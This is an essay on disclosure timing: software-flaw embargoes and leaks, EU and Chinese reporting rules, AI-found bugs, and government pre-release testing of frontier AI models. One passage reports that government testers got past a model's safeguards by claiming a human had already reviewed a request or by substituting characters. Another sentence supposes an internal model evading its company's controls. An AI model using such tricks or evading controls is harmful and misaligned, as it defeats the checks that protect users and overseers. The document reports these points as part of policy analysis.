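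In 2025 the suspected leak involved notices about SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cites an executive of the security company Trend Micro as saying that MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, the day before the patch.

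That timing is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence. About 53 days passed between the contest and the patch, and some partners knew about the flaw for the last 14. If attackers had found the flaw independently and started on a random day in that period, they would have had about a one-in-four chance of starting after the first notice. A leak isn't needed to explain the much larger wave of attacks from 18 July, because the first patch was incomplete and attackers had ten days to study it and find a way around it.

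Microsoft tightened the programme without publicly proving a leak. It reportedly stopped sending *proof-of-concept code*, a working demonstration of an attack, to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, says those companies now get only a general written description. According to Windows Central, they receive it at the same time as the patch, so they no longer get advance notice.

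The restriction also hurts Microsoft's customers in China, because the makers of their security products now have less time to prepare. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that keeping Chinese partners in the programme gave the United States more insight into what China can do. He also thought that little had been done to investigate which partners behaved responsibly. Without such an investigation, Microsoft can only exclude partners by country, which punishes the discreet ones and misses any leaker elsewhere.

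### When governments must hear about a flaw

Microsoft chooses its partners, but a growing number of governments demand the information by law. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Get Ready* as a change from voluntary sharing to legal duties.

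A manufacturer must send three reports on an exploited flaw: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. The early warning can be little more than a statement that attackers are exploiting the product and a list of the countries where it is used. The second report describes the general nature of the flaw. The detailed account of how serious it was comes after the fix, so the most sensitive details are sent when they are less dangerous.

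In an open letter of 3 October 2023, several dozen security experts from companies, universities and campaign groups objected that the European Commission's first draft, from 2022, would give government agencies across Europe access to a running record of unpatched flaws. They warned that hackers would have a strong reason to break into this record and that intelligence services might use the reports to spy on people. They also feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if manufacturers had to tell the government about every report. They proposed that manufacturers should report flaws within 72 hours of a fix or other effective protection becoming available to the public, and that governments should promise not to use the reports for surveillance or attacks.

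Lawmakers kept the early deadline but changed who sees what:

- The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so a researcher's harmless test doesn't trigger it.
- The report goes to one national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform. The national team normally forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but may delay doing so on security grounds.
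- In especially sensitive cases, even ENISA gets only an outline until the national team releases the rest.

The European Commission has since added a separate regulation on when teams may withhold notifications from each other. The law does not include the general ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted.

The power to delay could greatly reduce the chance of a leak. If five people in each of the EU's 27 national teams have access to a report on an unpatched flaw for 14 days, the illustrative rate gives a 31% chance of a leak. If only ten people have access, the chance is about 3%. A leak would also do less harm than in the SharePoint case, since at least one attacker already knows the flaw before the duty applies. However, it could still spread attacks from a few chosen victims to anyone using the software.

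The platform opened on time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), but many manufacturers may not have been ready for it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law, a higher share than the year before. Under-reporting may therefore have been a bigger problem than leaks in the platform's first three months. A leak from the platform would be hard to recognise, because attackers already exploiting the flaw could have spread the details themselves.

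#### China's 48-hour rule

China's rules go much further. Since 1 September 2021, companies that make network products sold in China have had to report any flaw they learn of in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The rules also forbid people to pass details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker. Most of these flaws are unknown to attackers when they are reported, so they are far more useful to a spy than flaws that someone is already using.

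In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the flaws with organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Moneyoval reports that some MAPP members also contribute to a flaw database under that agency's supervision. This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence has the opportunity to use reported flaws, but it doesn't link any particular attack to a flaw report.

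Microsoft wrote in its 2022 Digital Defense Report that Chinese state groups were making more use of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. Later figures don't show a steady rise. Google's analysts attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state-backed groups in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024. These counts don't rule out an effect, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and could attribute, and a careful spy agency would use zero-days rarely and quietly.

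The rule has affected companies. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, and told the volunteer maintainers on 24 November 2021. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because it had not told the government promptly. Other Chinese companies could conclude that they should report to the state first.

### How AI shortens embargoes

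Until recently, someone who found a software flaw could expect that nobody else would find it for a long time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the annual rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20%. At either rate, someone else is unlikely to find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo.

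The Linux kernel's security team now reports that several researchers regularly send it the same AI-found flaw, "often on the same day". It therefore tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat the flaw as public, though they should still hold back the program that demonstrates the attack. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

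In the formula, rediscovery works like a leak, with a daily chance that doesn't depend on how many people the finder tells. The first row of this table uses the RAND estimate, and the other rows are illustrations.

| How often an outsider finds the flaw | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% chance per year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Once every 60 days on average | 11% | 21% | 39% | 78% |
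| Once every 10 days on average | 50% | 75% | 95% | almost certain |

Rediscovery is harmless if the second finder is honest and joins the embargo. But the kernel team receives duplicates only from people who report what they find, and attackers with similar tools would keep quiet.

AI also helps attackers after a patch comes out. A patch shows which lines of code the maker changed, and a model can work back from them to the flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack. On that assumption, the extra 30 days of silence under the old policy kept the details from defenders while attackers already had them.

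On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped those 30 days. It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut the limit to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The fixed date also means the team doesn't have to negotiate with each maker over whether a flaw counts as fixed. It no longer has time to do so, because it finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

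Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. It too cited rising rediscovery. But Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a kind of delay that Silvanovich considers meaningless. The delay makes sense if many attackers lack a good model or the skill to use it, but if most have both, it gives users who haven't updated a false sense of safety.

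Anthropic gives makers less time to fix more dangerous flaws, while Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero is right about the chance of discovery, but Anthropic is also right to consider how much damage a flaw could do. A uniform deadline doesn't help a maker with ten programmers and forty reports decide which flaws to fix first.

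Software makers told Project Zero that if it suddenly shortened its deadline, they might rush to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, or decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Deadlines are also difficult for finders to enforce. Anthropic disclosed in the same announcement that some serious flaws it had reported were already past its 90-day limit and still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

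A deeper objection to shorter embargoes is that they don't produce faster patches. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted by iTnews, argued that AI had made flaws much easier to find without speeding up repairs as much, and that shortening or abolishing embargoes won't correct this imbalance. If a fix takes 60 days, publishing on day 30 exposes users for a month to any attacker who reads the report, while staying silent exposes them for the full 60 days, but only to attackers who have found the flaw themselves. Anthropic offers a patch with its reports where it can and makes exceptions for infrastructure that is slow to update. Silvanovich suggests that makers prepare other defences, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable feature.

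#### The PHP embargo of 2026

A large test of these ideas came from PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare prepared to block attacks.

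The secret lasted until just before the patches were due in October. Then a user of the discussion site Hacker News posted the catalogue numbers of the flaws to warn others that the coming PHP release was important. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known of any embargo and later apologised, and that other people were leaking too. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many websites went offline as a precaution until they could install the patches.

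The case is partly encouraging because so many organisations kept a secret for as long as two months. But it also makes the earlier distinction between leaks of existence and leaks of contents less comforting. An attacker used to learn very little from a catalogue number and a hint of urgency. With a model that can search all of PHP's code in hours, knowing that the code contains a critical flaw may be enough to find it. Project Zero's early announcements carry some of the same risk, although "macOS Frameworks" covers a great deal of code and most products have some flaw to find anyway.

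*AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes the process OpenAI proposed after the leak. Maintainers and researchers first build and test the fix. Organisations that need a head start, such as web hosts, are told next, followed by governments, a wider circle of operators and finally everyone. The maintainers decide who hears early, based on how well an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can handle confidential information. They would reconsider the timetable after a leak. OpenAI asked for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, which suggests that it had not settled the question after the PHP case.

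### The clearinghouse that the White House ordered

Trump's order of June 2026, which also covers voluntary testing of new models, told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, says the clearinghouse would coordinate AI-assisted searches for software flaws, check the findings, and manage disclosure and patch distribution. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those to help.

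A central clearinghouse could stop ten companies from reporting the same flaw to the same overworked volunteer. It could also warn organisations that software makers might overlook, such as a rural hospital. But it would hold details of unpatched flaws from many products in one place, which is what the European experts feared. A single leak from Microsoft's programme exposes a few flaws for a few days, whereas a break-in at a clearinghouse could expose every unpatched flaw it held.

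According to Zorz, OpenAI and its partners brought three government bodies into the PHP response: the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Zorz doesn't list the Treasury. One case can't show how much the clearinghouse does, but in October it was evidently not the only place to report a flaw. If a finder has to tell four offices instead of one, more people receive the information and the patch arrives no sooner.

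### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

Knowledge of an embargoed flaw is nearly worthless to attackers once users such as hospitals have installed the patch. Patches don't have the same effect when the secret is a model that can break into hospital software. The regulator's testers might find 40 flaws in May and the software's makers might fix all of them, but the model could find others in June. Thirty days' notice allows time for a first round of repairs but doesn't remove the model's ability to find more flaws.

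The developer can also restrain a model by training it to refuse certain requests, blocking suspicious users or limiting access to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos under Project Glasswing. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, a new safeguard can reach every user the same day, faster than most hospitals install a patch. A trick for getting around a safeguard is therefore much like an ordinary software flaw, and a short embargo makes sense while the developer blocks it. These measures don't work on a copy outside the developer's control. If thieves take the model, or the developer publishes its *weights* (the numbers that make it work), nobody can take back its abilities. Rival developers may also soon build models with the same abilities.

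A disclosure deadline hurries a software maker, whereas a notice period delays an AI developer. In software, the person who finds a flaw usually isn't the maker, and threatens to publish because the maker is slow. An AI developer that tests its own model is both finder and maker, and is usually in a hurry to release it. A leak hurts a software maker under embargo, but it might give an AI developer that already wanted to launch a good reason to bring the date forward.

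The recipients also need different things. A Linux distribution that receives a flaw and a tested patch knows what to do with its seven days. A hospital that hears only that a new model is good at breaking into hospitals can check its backups and disconnect systems it can spare, but it can't repair a flaw it hasn't been told about. Software makers need the specific flaws, and existing disclosure channels can deliver them privately, one maker at a time. For the managers' letter of 1 May, that would mean sending each maker the flaws in its own product and nothing about the model, the release date or anyone else's software.

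## Notice to governments before a model is released

In the invented hospital case, no law required the managers to write to a regulator. A real developer offering the same model in Europe and the United States would face several duties and requests, due months apart. European law can require notice before a model finishes training, while California's main report is due on release day. Government institutes run voluntary tests between those two points, and an American scheme, in place since June 2026, gives officials up to 30 days with a model before other outsiders receive it.

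### Legal duties in Europe and California

The earliest notice goes to the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 *floating-point operations*, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets this condition, or after it becomes known that it will. Companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, as the Act's explanatory *Recital 112* notes, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

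Suppose the company with the hospital software model had committed on 1 January to a training run of that size. Its notice would have been due by 15 January, 136 days before the planned release. If ten officials read the notice, the illustrative rate of 0.0002 per person per day gives a 24% chance that one of them would leak it before 31 May. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. In January nobody would know that the model could break into hospitals, so rivals would mostly learn from a leak that a large model was coming.

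A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission will reject the argument unless the developer substantiates it, so a developer seeking an exemption has to disclose more than one that accepts the rules. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but it must protect trade secrets, which should let it leave an unannounced model off the list until launch.

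Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not set out what the Commission or the developer should do if the information leaks.

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice later give the AI Office a much fuller document, the *model report*. It describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later. By then the model's existence is no longer secret, though details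 of dangerous tests still are.

California's SB 53 requires a public report no later than the release of a new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. The law does not give officials the report before the public, so there is no confidential period in which it could leak. The law also requires confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which Kodama and Chen explain are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule with the state.

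### Testing agreements

Developers give CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute access to their models as well as documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with CAISI before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that in earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI's testers found they could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

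A developer also has to trust the people who do the testing. CAISI has no permanent legal standing. In 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was its director for four days before the White House forced him out over his ties to Anthropic. Testers with experience at AI companies are valuable, but a company may hesitate to show an unreleased model to someone who recently worked for a rival.

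The British arrangement is also voluntary, but the law firm Skadden considers it more institutionalised than the American order (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

| Arrangement | What triggers it | When it is due | What the recipient gets | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | High-impact capabilities, presumed from training compute | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Article 78 |
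| EU Code of Practice, model report | Release in the EU | By release, with a short extension possible | Test results, safeguards and the case for release | Article 78 |
| SB 53, release report | A new or substantially changed model | By release | A public summary | The developer may redact |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Risk assessments of internal use | Usually every three months | A summary for the state's emergency office | Exempt from public records requests |
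| CAISI and UK institute testing | Agreement with the developer | Before release, as agreed | Use of the model, at CAISI sometimes with weaker safeguards | Terms agreed with the developer |
| US order of June 2026 | The developer's choice, for models that officials designate | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Use of the model | Confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure rules |

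### The American order of June 2026

On 20 May, Srivastava wrote that President Trump could sign an earlier version of the order as soon as the next day. Trump declined because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. The order he signed on 2 June was almost identical, as Pompilio pointed out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main difference was the length of government access, which was cut from up to 90 days in the May draft to up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

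Fourteen days' notice includes ten business days, half of what the EU's Code recommends for evaluators. Thirty days' notice is just long enough to include the full twenty business days. With ninety days, testers could report a problem, wait for the developer to fix it and test again, but there would also be much more time for a leak. The table uses the earlier illustration's assumptions of a background leak hazard of 1% a day and ten testers.

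| Government access | Chance of any leak | Added by the ten testers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 2 points |
| 30 days | 30% | 4 points |
| 90 days | 66% | 7 points |

The relevant column depends on whether testing delays the launch. If the company needs those weeks anyway to finish its safeguards and prepare its customers, the testers add only the few points of risk in the last column. If the model is ready and the company is waiting only for the government, the review accounts for all the risk in the middle column, including leaks by the company's own staff. The industry officials' preference for 14 days therefore makes more sense for a finished model than for one still in preparation.

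#### Which models it covers

The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials could widen or narrow the scheme without telling the public. Agencies may share their assessments with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, but it has to tell the government about the model to do so, which already gives notice.

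According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework that officials showed to companies in August defines a covered model as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Advance notice would be especially useful for these models because nobody can reverse their release. The exclusion lets the developer of a powerful open model release it without warning the government or anyone else.

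#### How the government protects what it receives

The White House order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. Axios reported that under the framework the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. The logs would serve some of the same purpose as an insider list in finance.

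Logs of access to the model don't cover everyone who hears the results, however. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, so a summary of the findings might reach many people who never use the model. If that summary listed the software that the model can break into, it could be more damaging than the model itself, because passing on a summary is much easier than stealing a model.

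A developer would also have trouble enforcing the promise of confidentiality, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A separate federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a prosecution would not restore the secret, and prosecutors would first have to identify the leaker.

The White House showed the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was unpublished as of 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders could not determine in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer outside the scheme therefore can't compare the framework's protections with those in Article 78 before deciding whether to join.

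### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a government review before the framework existed. It had been working with the administration on the launch of GPT-5.6 since before 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office then asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group at first.

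The request became public within about a day of OpenAI's staff hearing of it. On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The Information reported his memo on Thursday. The same day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) confirmed the request through its own source. OpenAI announced the limited launch on Friday.

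Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but the memo's large audience made a quick leak likely. If 3,000 employees read it, they would accumulate 3,000 recipient-days in one day, twice as many as fifty officials would in a month. At the illustrative rate, the chance of a leak on the first day would be 45%. By then, officials had known about the model for at least twelve days. A company worried about leaks from a regulator may therefore gain more by delaying its own staff memo until the morning of the announcement.

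OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company had shared its partners' names with the government and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. AP (2026) reported about 20 approved customers. OpenAI executives could not explain how officials chose them. According to Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company simply sent a list and got feedback on it. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

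The leak did little harm to the review. Customers and rivals learned of the restrictions a day early, but the testers could keep testing, and OpenAI was about to announce the model anyway. OpenAI also didn't respond by giving everyone access at once, although Altman said it had planned an open launch. It had strong reasons to wait, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline.

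#### Is the scheme really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls and the GPT-5.6 review together amount to a licence, and that a programme is voluntary only in name if companies expect punishment for refusing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one without any law to guide them. Levi and colleagues thought that a developer that did not take part might also find it harder to win government contracts.

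The administration calls the scheme voluntary. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because of GPT-5.6's abilities, not because they had decided to regulate more heavily. OpenAI described its delay as a short-term step. But the government's role later grew. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for which partners get early access to their cybersecurity programmes.

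In practice, GPT-5.6's release looks more like licensing than simple notice, since OpenAI held back the broad launch until officials agreed. Waiting for their agreement, as with any licence, keeps a leak from triggering an early launch. But a company that expects a preview to turn into weeks of approvals may tell officials nothing until the model is almost ready, even if it trusts all of them to keep the information confidential.

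### American testers before British ones

The administration also tried to control which government saw a model first. In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington could review frontier models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them.

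Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior American official who told Politico that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

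Securing American systems first makes sense if a model threatens systems that only America uses. But American and British hospitals often run the same software, so a fix for one protects the other. British officials who get notice late also have less time to prepare their hospitals for unfixed flaws.

Having governments test a model one after the other doesn't reduce the risk of leaks unless the second government does no testing before release. Suppose the American and British governments each have ten testers. If both test for the same 30 days, 20 people know about the model for 30 days, which makes 600 recipient-days. If the Americans test for 30 days and the British then test for 28, the total rises to 860, because the Americans still know about the model while the British test it. A developer in a hurry would probably skip the second test. The British institute could still examine the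 model after launch, but users would already have access to a model with any weakness it found.

### Have government testers leaked?

The best-known AI leaks of 2026 came from other places. Anthropic exposed the Mythos draft, and people familiar with the White House briefings told reporters about them. The press mostly learned about the politics of government testing: the draft order, the contents of the framework, the approval of OpenAI's customers and the request about Britain. The closest thing to a leaked test result came the day before GPT-5.6 launched, when Axios' anonymous source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The source may have worked for the government, for OpenAI or for neither, and the remark contained nothing an attacker could use.

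CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Suppose none of them led to a leak. If the true chance of a leak were above about 7% per evaluation, 40 evaluations without a leak would happen less than one time in twenty, so 7% is a reasonable upper limit. However, some of those models were already public, which left little to leak about them. If only ten were unreleased, the upper limit rises to 26%. If the public hears of only half of all leaks, the limits double to about 14% and 52%.

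At the illustrative rate, there is a 6% chance that one of ten testers would leak during a 30-day evaluation, so ten such evaluations would all stay secret more than half the time. With 50 people in each evaluation, the chance that all ten would stay secret is only 5%. A record with no leaks would therefore be some evidence that large groups of officials are more discreet than the illustration assumes, but it could not show that a small team is safe.

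A clean record would not rule out unreported leaks either. A tester who sold results to a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to tell a journalist. Evaluations also attract less attention when few people know about them, so CAISI's record from its quieter years may not predict what happens once the public is waiting for a particular model and can bet on its release date.

Testing would keep much of its benefit after a leak. If a reporter had revealed CAISI's work with Anthropic halfway through, the testers could still have found the two weaknesses and Anthropic could have fixed them. A leaked description of a trick is of little use if the developer blocks the trick before anyone outside can use the model. The hospital case is harder because the leak would reveal a flaw in other companies' software, which the developer can't fix by changing its model.

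### Early notice or a nearly finished model

At the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes technical sense because developers keep training models and adding safeguards until late in the process, so a model tested in March may have changed by May. Late submission also limits leaks. Telling ten officials a week before release adds up to 70 recipient-days, compared with 1,360 for the invented January notice to the European Commission.

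By the last week before release, though, a developer can change very little. It can block a particular trick, restrict who gets access or postpone the launch. Removing dangerous material from the training data could mean retraining the model, which takes months. The company may also have promised the model to customers, which would make it more resistant to a regulator's request for a delay. The review of GPT-5.6 shows that officials can still intervene days before a launch, but the only changes they are known to have made were to who could use the model and when.

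Belfield argues that companies should notify governments before training begins. A company could tell its government the planned dates, the amount of computing, the kind of data and the abilities it expects. If the data included many biological sequences, for instance, officials could ask about the risk of biological misuse while the company could still leave some of the sequences out. Officials could also check these details against one another. Researchers can roughly predict a model's abilities from the computing and data used to train it, so officials would have reason to question a company that planned an enormous training run but forecast modest abilities.

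Such early notice would reveal commercial plans rather than attack methods. Belfield acknowledged that competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, but thought that giving them to a government, unlike passing them privately to selected competitors, should not raise competition concerns. The European rules already follow a similar sequence, with a brief notice early on and a detailed report at release. The weak point is the period between the two, when the developer is learning what its model can do and neither document has to describe it.

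### Should notice depend on release at all?

A more basic criticism is that duties shouldn't be tied to a model's release. Companies launch models in a rush. If a model can't be released until a report is complete, the staff writing the report come under great pressure to finish it, even if its quality suffers. They may also have to drop more useful safety work. Because the pressure is commercial, requiring more documents makes it worse.

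Release may also come after much of the danger. Employees can use a model for months before customers do. In that time, thieves can steal it, or it might evade the company's controls while working on internal projects. A duty to notify only at release would not cover a model the company never releases. If the duty is burdensome enough, it may encourage a company to keep its strongest models private.

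Critics therefore prefer reports on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, or within a month or so after each release. The reports would also cover internal models that are much more capable than anything the company sells. A company could wait a few months before disclosing some details. Delayed reporting would reduce forced leaks, in which a rule makes a company reveal a future product, because the reports would mostly describe models that people already use rather than products that rivals don't yet know about.

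The main drawback of quarterly reporting is that the length of notice depends on where the launch falls in the calendar, and hospitals might get none. For the hospital software model, a report covering April to June would reach the regulator at the end of June, a month after the planned launch. If the company had finished the model in late March instead of April, the first-quarter report could have given the regulator two months' warning.

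Supporters of delayed reports answer that the previous model's results can serve as evidence about the next one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the company's safeguards have a margin to spare, a regulator can learn most of what it needs to know about the June model from a report on the March one. That assumption is weakest when capabilities jump unexpectedly, which is also when warning matters most. The White House drew up its order after Mythos had shown such a jump in hacking ability, which a report on the previous model would not have revealed. Faster progress would also call for more frequent reports, which would bring back much of the rush.

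Release is also easy to observe, whereas lawyers could argue for months over whether an internal model is "much more capable" than the public one. A threshold based on training compute is clearer, but it measures what went into the model and may miss improvements from better methods.

Audits of the whole company could avoid some of these problems. An auditor would examine the rules for deciding when to test a model and whom to tell, and check that staff follow them, without necessarily seeing each model's results. On 3 December 2026, leaders of AI companies and of the administration's AI task force agreed in a nonbinding accord that developers should hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor could find that a company routinely rushes its tests, but would not necessarily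 warn hospitals about a particular model.

Scheduled reports therefore suit risks inside the company, and notice before release suits testing and preparing defences. California's quarterly summaries already cover internal risks, and they could be more useful if developers used the option of agreeing a different schedule. A developer could arrange to send an extra summary whenever an internal model does much better than its predecessor on a test of dangerous capabilities. For the hospital software model, that summary would have gone out in April, before the managers had to decide anything about the launch, and it would not have needed to mention 31 May.

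## Revealing a model's capabilities in stages

A developer stages disclosure by deciding who belongs to each audience, when each audience hears about a model and how much detail it gets. The developer stages access by deciding who may use the model, from what date and in which version.

Staged access always involves some disclosure, but users may not learn much about what the model can do. A customer who tries the hospital software model on billing letters may never discover that it can break into hospital computer systems.

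A company can also stage access to a model and information about it separately. It could open a model to everyone at once but send the details of its biological weapons tests only to a regulator and publish a summary months later. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in April 2026, when it published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model that few people could use. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card without selling the model.

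### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI staged access to the model but from the start told everyone roughly what it could do. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper and samples from the full version, which had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. At first the public could download only a version less than a tenth of that size, because OpenAI feared that the full model would help people mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released a version with about 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Selected research groups got the larger versions early.

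Each stage gave OpenAI evidence for deciding on the next. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector could recognise about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered this rate too low to rely on the detector alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.

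Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and of keeping the model from academics who could have checked its claims. The delay's effectiveness also depended on nobody else building a copy. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original more than two months later.

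GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, so the lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the stages worked. OpenAI also couldn't have reversed any stage, because people kept the versions they had downloaded.

### Claude Mythos from March to July 2026

Anthropic ran Claude Mythos on computers that it controlled or rented, so it could both grant and withdraw access. The table shows how knowledge of the model and access to it changed after Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement in March.

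| Date in 2026 | What outsiders knew | Who could use what |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 March | Early testers knew of the model | Early testers could use it |
| 26 March | The public learnt its name, its strength at hacking and the release plan | No known change |
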